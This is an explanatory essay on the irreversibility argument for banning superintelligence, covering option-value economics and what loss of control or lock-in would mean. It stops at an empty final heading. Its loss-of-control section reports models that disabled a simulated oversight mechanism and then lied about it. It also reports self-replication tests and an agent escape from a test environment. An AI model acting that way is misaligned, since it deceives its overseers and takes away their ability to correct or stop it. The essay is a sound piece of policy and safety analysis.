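# The irreversibility asymmetry between banning superintelligence and building it

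## The argument and the terms it uses

The irreversibility asymmetry is an argument for banning the development of superintelligence. A government can lift a ban it regrets, but if it lets a company build superintelligence, it may be unable to reverse that decision because the system is beyond human control or everyone is dead. This gives someone who is unsure which policy is right a reason to start with a ban. Economists applied the same reasoning to the logging of virgin forests in the 1970s, and others have since applied it to climate change and genetically modified crops.

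Superintelligence means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This wording follows the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public call for a prohibition that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, launched in October 2025. It has gathered more than 71,000 signatures. Nobody has built such a system, but according to the statement's preamble, many leading AI companies aim to do so in the coming decade. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (in a copy dated 2026), uses the lower bar of outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks.

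In practice, a ban on superintelligence has to cover less capable AI too. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risk of extinction from AI. They expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at human level across all cognitive domains, to come first, and they fear that it could take over AI research and reach superintelligence within months or a few years. Their treaty would therefore forbid any new training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that many. People could go on using existing models, but a ban would also give up any benefits from new models that exceed the limit yet fall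 well short of superintelligence.

### Three kinds of ban, and how they differ from a pause

The mildest way to hold a technology back is a pause of fixed length. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on AI companies to stop training more powerful models for six months. None of the major companies did, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. If nobody acts during such a pause, work resumes on the stated date, so those who want more time have to win a new decision. A ban stays in force until somebody with the authority to lift it does, which means that those who want work to resume have to win the decision instead.

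A permanent ban is meant to last forever, whatever anyone later learns. A repealable ban also has no end date, but later decision-makers can lift it. A conditional ban is a repealable ban that states in advance what must be true before they lift it.

Some of the firmest opponents of building superintelligence today do not want a permanent ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. On the book's companion site, *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* answers no. The page expresses doubt that research can stop completely, and it calls an everlasting regime "a poor choice" even if one could work. The hope is to buy time, perhaps decades, in which biotechnology could produce much more intelligent human researchers, who might then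 make the transition to superintelligence safely. The page also rejects as a false dichotomy the choice between plowing ahead and letting civilization fade out on a single planet.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the same institute as the draft treaty, describes a repealable ban. It aims for a global halt that can "last as long as we need, be that years, decades, or centuries". The agenda distinguishes this from a short domestic pause, which could take advantage of the concentration of frontier development in the United States. Under the halt, the list of permitted AI activities would grow as understanding improved. The agenda leaves open what conditions might justify an exception for a single secure and closely monitored project.

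Other advocates say less about how a ban would end. In June 2026, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called in Persuasion for an international ban but gave no end date or test for lifting it. Later governments could repeal such a ban, though they would have no agreed standard for deciding when.

The October 2025 statement is a conditional ban. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed it, wrote that it "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a demand for adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction.

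Russell has a point about the spirit of the text, which resembles the rule that a drug company must show a medicine is safe before selling it. But nobody may build superintelligence until both conditions hold, so Castanet's summary of the letter as calling for a ban "unless some conditions are met" is reasonable. The wording is also stricter than Russell's gloss, because "not lifted before" makes the two conditions necessary for ending the prohibition but doesn't guarantee that meeting them is enough. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether there is a consensus, which is one of the conditions for ending the ban.

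### The argument as four premises

With these terms in place, the argument goes as follows.

1. Building superintelligence may be irreversible.
2. A ban leaves it possible to build superintelligence later.
3. People will know more later than they do now about whether building it is safe and wise.
4. When one option is reversible, another may not be, and knowledge is on its way, the reversible option deserves extra weight.

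It follows that a ban deserves extra weight, on top of whatever its ordinary benefits and costs may be.

Nearly all of this appears in a passage of *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre allows that humanity may one day choose to build systems more powerful and more independent than tools. He argues that it should do so only after it has the scientific understanding and the governance to do it safely, because this is a "momentous and irreversible decision" that humanity as a whole should take deliberately. Prince Harry, another signatory of the October statement, expressed the first premise as "There is no second chance."

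The argument requires only the "may" in its first premise, and it doesn't require the outcome to be bad. Aguirre writes that a superhuman AI might or might not treat people well, but that the future would belong to it. If it did treat them well, being unable to reverse the change would be no loss. The premise matters because people have to decide whether to build such an AI before they know how it would treat them.

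Whether the second premise is true depends on the kind of ban. It is true of repealable and conditional bans, at least while somebody keeps both the authority to lift them and the means to build superintelligence, but false of a permanent ban that works as intended. The argument needs the third premise to mean that people will gain knowledge relevant to this particular decision. That is harder to grant than the looser claim that people usually learn things as time passes, because a ban stops some of the work that might produce the relevant knowledge.

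The four premises imply that the freedom to decide again later has some value, but they don't establish how much. Suppose an official treats both policies as final and judges building now to be better than banning by 10 units, on whatever scale she uses. She then notices that a ban would let her successors decide again. She should ban if that freedom is worth more than 10 units to her and build if it is worth less. Economists have a formal account of this value of waiting, which depends on how much people will learn and how likely they are to act on what they learn.

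The asymmetry argument is often made alongside a separate argument based on the size of the harm. Scher and colleagues write that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, which would support a ban even if nobody ever learned anything more about AI. The asymmetry argument adds the value of being able to choose later, which economists call option value. An advocate may want both arguments, but an objection to one can leave the other intact. For instance, if waiting taught us nothing, the third premise would fail, but a 10% chance of extinction would still be 10%.

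### What "irreversible" means

"Irreversible" has a trivial sense, and the argument fails if it relies on that sense. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein begins by conceding that every loss is irreversible, because time runs one way. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he cannot get the afternoon back. If officials delay an oil project in Alaska for five years, the oil it would have produced in those years will not be available then. In this sense, a year spent building superintelligence and a year spent under a ban are equally irreversible, so irreversibility cannot count in favour of either.

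The same point came up in an online exchange about slowing AI development. One participant argued for delay because the changes AI brings will very likely be irreversible, and raising the chance of an excellent future by 2 percent matters far more than getting there ten years earlier. The other replied that all actions are in a sense irreversible, large ones more so than small ones, so the argument amounts to a general rule for delaying large changes. Following that rule would have meant delaying the industrial revolution and much social and moral progress. The first participant answered that people at the time probably could not have used the extra years to learn anything relevant, but that delay might have been right if they could have. The first participant added that a good result does not show that caution was wrong beforehand.

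The challenge is fair, but the answer to it succeeds because it appeals to the third premise. None of the four premises is about the size of a change. They require that somebody could learn something useful in the meantime and that one of the options would leave no way to use that knowledge. The industrial revolution does show that the rule needs both requirements, because without them, a feeling that big changes are hard to undo could be used to argue against almost everything.

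In the discussion of superintelligence, "irreversible" should exclude the trivial sense and cover two others. A change may be physically impossible to undo, as human extinction would be. Or people could in principle undo it, but only with consequences that no later decision-maker could bear. Aguirre describes this second situation when he writes that a deployed system is "exceedingly difficult to roll back", especially once others have copied its capabilities. A country whose economy and army had come to depend on AI might be in the same position, able to switch the systems off but unable to survive doing it.

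Sunstein suggests that reversibility may be a continuum, and that the useful question is what it would cost to undo a change. People can restore a lost forest at great expense, but they cannot bring back 200 people killed by a year of air pollution. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2017) adds intermediate cases, where something can be done but it is not enough, or where outsiders can never know whether it is enough. Writers on AI also treat irreversibility as a matter of degree. Scher and colleagues call the permanent disempowerment of humanity by AI a "more irreversible" risk than war or mass surveillance, reasoning that humanity could probably survive those.

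Whether an act looks reversible also depends on how someone describes it. Sunstein gives the example of a highway that a government builds in May. A later government can tear the road up, but the decision is final under a narrow description, because nothing else will happen on that land in May. Similarly, nobody can revoke "not building superintelligence in 2027" after 2027, but a legislature can revoke "prohibiting superintelligence" whenever it likes. The description also matters for building superintelligence. "Training a model" sounds reversible because the developer can delete the file, while "handing control of the economy to a model" does not. Either side can gain an unearned advantage by describing its own option broadly and the other narrowly, so a fair comparison has to describe both equally broadly.

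Irreversibility is also not enough by itself to justify caution. Sunstein points out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, yet nobody wants a special principle to prevent it. The change must also be large and for the worse. Sunstein thinks irreversibility does more than make a serious harm more serious. If that were all it did, the asymmetry argument would reduce to the argument from a 10% chance of extinction. He separates two ideas. The first is option value, which gives a reason to give something up now for the ability to respond later. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) bases a principle on it. When a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or how likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later.

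The second idea is that some losses are unique. When a tiger species dies out, people do not experience the loss as a sum of money that some other good could match. Many would say the same, even more strongly, about the loss of humanity. According to Sunstein, this idea can shape how people think about what they might lose, but it does not establish which policy to adopt or how much to give up to prevent the loss. The asymmetry argument therefore depends on option value.

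Sunstein takes three conditions for option value from the economist Anthony Fisher. The future costs and benefits of the alternatives must be uncertain, it must be possible that time will reduce the uncertainty, and "one or more of the alternatives" must be irreversible. When these conditions hold, the reversible alternatives have an extra value. The premises about superintelligence fit this pattern closely, with the ban as the reversible alternative.

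Fisher's phrase "one or more" allows for a harder case, however, because every alternative might be irreversible in some serious respect. Sunstein found this in climate policy. Firms cannot recover the money they spend on cutting emissions, and a country that gives up coal may turn to nuclear power, which threatens lasting harms of its own. He writes that we are often dealing with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". The two main replies to the asymmetry argument are that a permanent ban would itself be irreversible, and that delay causes losses nobody can recover, even if a later government lifts the ban.

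## Why irreversibility and learning give waiting a value

The economic theory behind the asymmetry argument began with the problem of whether to develop a tract of wild land. A public agency can preserve the land today and still develop it later, but it cannot get the wilderness back after developing it. The agency knows roughly what development would bring in now. It doesn't know how much people will value the wilderness in the future, but it expects to learn more.

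Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how such an agency should decide. They began with the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage had treated a matter of probabilities as certain. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year, which he called the irreversibility effect. Someone who expects more information before a later choice should take a less irreversible position today. People seem to do this in practice. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for Henry's result in experimental subjects' choices.

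### Why averages undervalue the reversible choice

Fisher and Hanemann (1989) set out a simple version of the land problem in *Option Value*. There are two periods, and the agency develops either the whole tract or none of it. Wild land is 0 and developed land is 1. B₁ is the benefit in the first period and B₂ is the benefit in the second. The agency knows only B₁. E stands for an average over the possibilities, weighted by how likely they are.

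Suppose first that the agency will learn nothing between the two periods. When the second decision comes, it can only choose whichever use of the land has the better average. Preserving the land now is then worth

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]}.

Now suppose that the agency will learn the true benefits before it decides again. It can then choose whichever use has actually turned out better, so preserving now is worth

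B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}].

Developing now is worth B₁(1) + E[B₂(1)] in both cases, since the agency has no second decision left for the information to improve.

Preserving is never worth less with learning than without it, and it is worth more whenever the information might change the second decision. The wilderness turns out to be more valuable in some futures, and development in others. An agency that has learned which future it is in chooses the better use every time, while one that relies on averages sometimes chooses the worse. An analyst who replaces the uncertain benefits with their averages therefore values developing now correctly but undervalues preserving.

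The analyst undervalues preservation by an amount called the quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea, and Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, analysed how it relates to the ordinary value of information. Quasi-option value is a conditional value of information, the value of learning about the future to someone who has not yet developed the land. Someone who has already developed it would gain nothing from the same information.

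Fisher and Hanemann assume an agency that maximises its expected benefits, and their result holds even if the agency is indifferent to risk.

Fisher and Hanemann's own, partly hypothetical example involves a wild relative of corn from a remote mountain range in the Mexican state of Jalisco. The plant grows back every year, and breeders might be able to produce a commercial corn that does the same. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the habitat would bring any such benefit and a 90% chance that developing it would bring some benefit. On average, future development was worth $3.111 billion and future preservation only $0.763 billion, yet the quasi-option value was still $0.328 billion. An agency that preserved the land could still develop it in the second period, so the higher average value of future development was no reason to develop at once. An agency that ignored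 learning would develop immediately if doing so brought in any more in the first period than preservation would, but one that took learning into account should do so only if the difference were at least $0.328 billion.

Quasi-option value is never negative, but waiting can still be the wrong choice. The economist A. Myrick Freeman disputed the first point in 1984. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) replied in *Quasi-Option Value* that he had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. They quote Arrow and Fisher's caveat that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way". An irreversible project can therefore still be worth doing if its benefits are large enough.

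Freeman and his critics did agree that quasi-option value is a result of a properly structured analysis, not a separate input to it. In an argument about a ban, someone who has already counted the better decisions people could make after waiting would therefore count the same benefit twice by adding a premium because building is irreversible.

### Waiting as an investment option

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea for business investment in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. In their example, a firm is deciding whether to build a factory that will make one widget per period forever, and it cannot recover the cost of building it. The firm knows the current price of widgets but not next period's price, which will then last forever.

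Suppose that the factory costs $1,000 and that a widget sells for $100 this year. From next year the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal chances, and the interest rate is 10%. If the firm builds now, it gets $100 this year plus later sales worth an average of $1,000 today. The total is $100 more than the factory costs, so under the usual rule the firm should invest. But if the firm waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price has gone up. The factory would then be worth $1,650, for a profit of $650. The chance of this is 50%, so the average profit is $325, or about $295 in today's money. The firm therefore does better by waiting, even though it gives up a year of sales.

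Dixit and Pindyck's option value differs from the quasi-option value of the land problem. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, showed that quasi-option value measures what learning adds for someone who waits, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value measures what waiting adds, with learning included, over the best choice available to someone who must decide now or never. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, had argued that the two were formally equivalent. He was right that the ability to postpone a decision and the information gained by waiting are each useful because of the other.

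Traeger splits the total value of waiting into quasi-option value and what he calls simple option value, which is the value of being able to carry out the project later even if nothing new is learned. Waiting is better if the two together exceed the net value of carrying out the project now rather than never.

### The example applied to superintelligence

Suppose a government can either allow superintelligence now or ban it for one period and then decide again. The status quo is worth 0, a success is worth +100 and a catastrophe is worth −300. The chance of success is 0.8. Outcomes after the delay are worth 0.9 times as much as they would be now (a discount factor of 0.9). These numbers are invented, and readers can substitute their own.

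Building now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20, and never building is worth 0. If an official had to choose between these two policies once and for all, she should build.

She can also wait. If she learns nothing in the meantime, she faces the same gamble one period later, when it is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, or 2 units less than building now. But suppose a perfect test will reveal, before she decides again, whether superintelligence would succeed. She would build if the test came out well and keep the ban otherwise. The test has an 80% chance of coming out well, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72.

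The information adds 54 units, which is the quasi-option value. It equals 0.9 × 0.2 × 300, the discounted harm of the catastrophes the test lets her avoid. Fisher and Hanemann derived the same relationship for land. When developing is worthwhile on average, the quasi-option value is the possible loss multiplied by its probability.

A perfect test is a lot to hope for, so suppose instead that the official has only some chance, L, of learning the answer during the delay, and otherwise learns nothing and builds anyway. Waiting is then worth 18 + 54L, which is more than 20 whenever L is greater than 2/54, or about 3.7%. With a 10% chance of learning the answer, waiting is worth 23.4.

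A 3.7% chance of decisive learning is enough to justify a ban because the delay loses only 2 units and the catastrophe is so bad. The threshold is much higher for people who are more confident of success. If the chance of success is 0.9, the chance of decisive learning has to exceed about 22%, and if it is 0.95, about 59%. Above roughly 0.968, building now is better than waiting even for a perfect test. A person could therefore accept everything Arrow and Fisher proved and still oppose a ban because they think catastrophe is unlikely enough.

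The result also depends on how much value is lost to delay. With a 10% chance of learning, waiting is worth 26 units multiplied by the discount factor, so building now is better once that factor falls below about 0.77. If the period lasts ten years, a factor of 0.9 corresponds to losing about 1% of the value per year, and a factor of 0.77 to losing about 2.6%. Reasonable people could disagree about which of two such close annual rates is right. If the perfect test were certain to arrive, waiting would be better at any factor above 0.25.

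The official's original choice changes if success is slightly less likely. At a 0.7 chance of success, building now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, so never building, which is worth 0, is better. Waiting for a perfect test is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63. All 63 units are quasi-option value, because an official who learned nothing would keep the ban and get 0. The information now lets her build in cases where she would otherwise have missed a success.

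| Policy | Value if the chance of success is 0.8 | Value if it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 20 | −20 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 18 | 0 |
| Wait with a 10% chance of decisive learning | 23.4 | 6.3 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 72 | 63 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 |

At a 0.8 chance of success, waiting for a perfect test is worth 72 units, of which 54 are quasi-option value and 18 are simple option value. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is 52, because it subtracts the 20 units the official could have had by building at once. If the chance of decisive learning were only 2%, the quasi-option value would still be positive, at about 1.1, but waiting would be worth only 19.1 units. That is less than the 20 from building now, so the official should build, and Dixit and Pindyck's option value would be zero. An advocate of a ban who shows that waiting has "option value" in the sense of quasi-option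 value has therefore not yet shown that waiting is better than building now.

Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive even if the average stays the same. Suppose a success is worth +175 and a catastrophe −600. At a 0.8 chance of success, building now is still worth 20, but the value of waiting for a perfect test rises from 72 to 126, because the official can take the larger gain and avoid the larger loss. Many people expect superintelligence to go either extremely well or extremely badly. If they are right, information about which it will be is very valuable.

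### What the example implies for a permanent ban

In the table, "never build" means a permanent ban, while the rows about waiting describe a ban that can be repealed. At a 0.8 chance of success, the calculation ranks a repealable ban with a 10% chance of learning first, building now second, and a permanent ban last.

At a 0.7 chance of success, a permanent ban beats building now by 20 units, but it loses to a repealable ban if there is any chance of decisive learning. Officials who can lift a ban can also leave it in place if they learn nothing or get bad news, so they should do at least as well as officials who cannot lift it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a venture investor's model of companies deciding when to adopt AI, reaches the same conclusion: "Costless waiting weakly dominates permanent inaction".

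Someone could still prefer a permanent ban, but would need a reason that the example leaves out. The most obvious reason is distrust of later officials. The example assumes that they will read the evidence correctly and act on it in everyone's interest, but they might lift the ban under commercial or military pressure while superintelligence is still too dangerous.

### The conditions for waiting to pay

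The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that there is nothing to gain by delay if people can't learn anything in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann add that Arrow and Fisher's result assumes the information can arrive without any development. If people could get it only by developing, that would strengthen the case for some development. The case for a ban therefore depends heavily on how much people could learn about superintelligence without building more capable systems.

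For waiting to have value, what people learn must also be able to change the decision. Suppose that the chance of success is initially 0.8, and that the official has a test that predicts whether superintelligence would succeed or fail and is equally accurate in both cases. If the test is right 90% of the time, waiting for it is worth 59.4 units, compared with 72 for a perfect test. If it is right only 55% of the time, waiting is worth nothing. Even after a bad result, the chance of success would be about 77%, and building is worthwhile on average above 75%, so the official would build whatever the result and lose 2 units from the delay. The test becomes useful only when its accuracy exceeds about 57%.

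Later officials also need the power and the will to act on what they learn. With a perfect test, waiting is worth 72 units if they follow the result. If they would build regardless of the result, waiting is worth 18, the same as if they had learned nothing. It is also worth 18 if they are so reluctant to lift the ban that they build only a quarter of the time when the test comes out well. In both cases, waiting is worse than building now.

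Finally, the option must still be available when the later decision is made. Tewari, drawing on earlier work on business strategy, notes that not every decision made in stages is a real option, because the holder needs a credible right to act later. A breached ban might not preserve that right. Suppose that under a ban, a less careful developer could secretly build superintelligence straight away, with only a 0.7 chance of success, and that allowing superintelligence now would prevent this. If a perfect test is coming, the ban is still better unless the chance of such a breach exceeds about 57%. But if the chance of decisive learning is only 10%, a breach probability of about 8% is enough to make building now the better choice, so a government that expects to learn little needs very good enforcement to justify a ban.

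The example also assumes that only building is irreversible. If delay causes a permanent loss too, that loss counts against waiting.

Waiting may also be worthwhile because the project itself could improve, a reason that is easy to confuse with learning. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post on option value in altruistic decisions, points out that delay can be worthwhile if one expects either a better-informed decision or a better project later. Safety research might make superintelligence less likely to go wrong without revealing whether a particular system would. In the example, the delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success from 80% to just 80.6%, even if the official learns nothing about which outcome she will get. This benefit isn't quasi-option value. An advocate who relies on it needs evidence that safety will improve during a ban, whereas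 one who relies on learning needs evidence that people will come to know more about the danger.

### When better information favours commitment

So far the official could only build or not build in the first period. In 1980, the economist Larry Epstein considered decisions about how much to commit, such as how large a factory to build. He found that expecting better information later can lead someone to commit more today.

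Epstein's result concerns how committing slightly more now affects the best payoff available later. That effect depends on what the decision-maker will believe by then. Someone who expects better information should commit less now if the graph of the effect against those beliefs bends downward (is concave), and more if it bends upward.

One of his examples is a firm that buys machinery now and hires workers later, once it knows more about the price of its product. If workers can easily replace machines, the prospect of learning the price leads the firm to buy fewer machines, because it can adjust its hiring later. If workers are of little use without machines, the same prospect can lead it to buy more, because it needs the machines in place to take advantage of a high price.

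Something similar can happen with a fixed supply of food. Someone who strongly wants to eat about the same amount each week may save a large reserve if she doesn't know how long the winter will last. If she expects a reliable forecast soon, she may eat more today, even though she can't get that food back. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, likewise finds that the effect fails when people are unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

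Economists disagree about how often this matters. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than Epstein and his successors suggested. Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the effect can hold without it. They also argue that the machinery example is not a counterexample under a less restrictive definition of flexibility. They accept two exceptions, which they consider special and "probably not empirically important". Hanemann and Fisher helped develop the theory they are defending, though this has no bearing on whether Epstein's condition is necessary.

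Neither side disputes that, in an all-or-nothing choice, the prospect of learning can only strengthen the case for waiting. If building superintelligence ends all later choice, later information cannot make building now any better. It can make waiting better but never worse, because the official can ignore it. The improvement may still be too small to change her decision.

A real ban would also involve matters of degree, such as where to set the limit on training computation in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Expecting to learn more isn't always a reason for a lower limit. If negotiators were confident that warning signs would appear in time to tighten the limit, they might reasonably allow more computation today than if they expected to learn nothing new.

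## Whether building superintelligence closes off every later choice

The calculations so far have treated building superintelligence as a final decision. It leads to either success or catastrophe, and each is an absorbing state, meaning that the official cannot change it by any later choice. If she could switch off a system that went wrong, building would also preserve some option value, and a ban would lose part of its advantage.

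Building superintelligence could end later choice in four main ways. Everyone could die, people could permanently lose control of AI, somebody could use AI to lock the world's institutions or values in place indefinitely, or the software could spread so widely that nobody could recall it. These outcomes would take different choices away from different people, and most would come some time after a developer finishes training a model.

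### Extinction

Extinction ends every choice for everyone, including people not yet born. Scher and colleagues think an AI might kill people deliberately, for example to stop them from making powerful competitors, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that leave out human survival. Either way, the AI would need some means of acting on the world, so a developer can still delete a newly trained model that has none.

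The point of no return therefore lies somewhere between training and disaster, and people may not notice when they pass it. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems of alignment (getting an AI to pursue what people intend) to appear only when AI is so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, AI developers could not learn from the failures that matter most, as aircraft engineers learn from crashes.

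Des Browne, a former UK Defence Secretary, compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026). Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some of the scientists worried that it could ignite the atmosphere. They went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Browne points out that leading AI scientists have made no calculation showing that the risk from superintelligence is negligible. He adds that a nuclear weapon cannot copy itself or resist being shut down. A state that regrets building nuclear weapons can take them apart, as South Africa did around 1990, but a superintelligence might prevent its makers from dismantling it.

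Nobody knows how likely extinction is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, researchers considered what would happen if AI outperformed humans at every task. Of those who answered, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. Most gave a lower chance, and an extremely bad outcome might not be permanent.

### Lasting loss of human control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI risk, with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The definition in the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which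 could describe a problem that people hadn't solved yet.

Only the cases where reversal is impossible are absorbing states in the strict sense. Cases where reversal would require an extreme sacrifice are irreversible if no later decision-maker could make that sacrifice. Otherwise, they still leave a choice, though a terrible one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole incident response scheme on this distinction.

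The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In the severe cases nobody, including the developer, could do these things. People might still be alive and make many other decisions. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, the permanent cases range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity, and they don't always lead to extinction or catastrophe.

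The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes an even milder possibility: an irreversible loss of control over some AI systems "is not necessarily catastrophic". For example, a program could keep copying itself around the internet while doing little damage. Nobody could get rid of it, but people would go on governing themselves much as before. Whether an irreversible loss of control would end humanity's power to choose therefore depends on which systems people lose control of and what those systems can do.

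Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for the severe cases: an AI is able to undermine human control, it tends to use that ability, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. A system with access to cloud computing, for example, has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks, such as setting up new servers or sending out copies of itself. Until all three conditions hold, people can still intervene, for instance by withdrawing the system's permissions.

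People could also lose control without any AI rebelling. Bengio and colleagues use the term "passive loss of control" for cases where people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that they no longer govern the result. This would not happen on any particular day. Each step might be easy to reverse when people take it, but reversing all of them after twenty years might be unbearably disruptive.

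### The evidence on loss of control

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems, warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that unintended behaviour could in the worst case lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". The institute calls this outcome uncertain but says that many experts take it seriously.

The institute's most relevant tests concern self-replication, because a system that can copy itself elsewhere is hard to shut down. On 11 simplified tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep access to them. The institute thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed,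 since an AI would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. It had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

Bengio and colleagues similarly concluded that the systems of that time showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control. In one laboratory study, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. These results show that models can behave this way under such instructions, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use.

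Both assessments are old for such a fast-moving field. The institute's tests cover models released up to October 2025, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that the length of task AI can complete alone doubles every seven months on average. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later contained them. This shows that an escape need not be permanent when the agents are no more capable than those were. It doesn't show that people could contain a superintelligence, which would be better than people at hiding and at anticipating countermeasures.

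Philip Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, cites both assessments in support of a ban in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026), and quotes the institute's warning about irreversible loss of control. That warning supports the premise that building superintelligence may be irreversible, but it doesn't establish that irreversible loss of control is likely. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. Some consider it implausible because they believe AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues find too little evidence to determine whether, or how, today's AI abilities would grow into such a danger.

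### Institutions or values that nobody can change

A superintelligence could obey its owners perfectly and still end other people's choices. Writers on the long-term future call this kind of permanence "lock-in". Under one definition collected in *What is lock-in*, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Lock-in can therefore be narrow. For example, a world that had permanently abolished slavery would still have left nearly everything else open.

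Past rulers who wanted to make their institutions permanent failed because they died, their successors wanted other things, officials bent the rules, or rivals overthrew them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence could remove these obstacles.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a computer could store somebody's values in far more detail than a written law, which leaves later readers to dispute what its authors meant. Many copies, checked against each other for errors, could keep the record exact for as long as the hardware was maintained. An institution staffed by AI could then act on those values without ageing or handing over to a new generation. Copies in many places would protect it from local disasters, and enough economic and military power would protect it from rivals. They conclude that such an institution could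 probably pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

*The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* explains how somebody might use a constitution to close off later choices. The essay comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

1. The founders train an AI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AI's goal.
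2. They give the AI the power to enforce it.
3. They store copies of the AI's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, in several places.
4. As the working AIs learn and change, the founders or their successors reload the original to check that the working AIs still have the goals they started with.

The last step addresses the problem that made earlier attempts fail. It is as if the people who wrote a constitution could return every generation, with their memories and opinions intact, to inspect the judges.

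Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that this would be technically feasible, not that it will happen. They assume that AI can match people at essentially all the relevant work and that somebody can give it goals it will reliably keep. They also assume that the institution starts out with, or acquires, so much power that nobody can overthrow it. They suggest that this could happen if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set the institution up. Forethought's essay is also cautious, and its author is "not very confident" that such events will occur.

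The assumption about power seems the most doubtful. If several countries had comparable AI, each might preserve its own goals, but none could impose them on the rest. They could still bargain or go to war, so the outcome would not be fixed. Even an institution that kept an exact copy of its founders' goals might apply its old rules badly in circumstances the founders never imagined, and lose the resources it needed to survive.

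If the assumptions held, though, no one outside the institution could change what it had fixed. The founders might lose that power too. If they didn't instruct the AI to accept amendments, it could enforce the original constitution against them after they changed their minds. The arrangement would become irreversible when the AI gained enough power to defeat all opposition, which could be years after its training.

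Solving alignment would make accidental loss of control less likely but deliberate lock-in easier, because a group can only use AI to make its own values permanent if the AI does what the group wants. An AI that escaped human control could use the same methods to preserve goals that no human had chosen.

The argument also applies to AI that merely matches humans, so lock-in could happen before anyone builds superintelligence. A ban that covered only superintelligence would not prevent this, but a lower limit, like the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, might.

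### Weights and methods that nobody can recall

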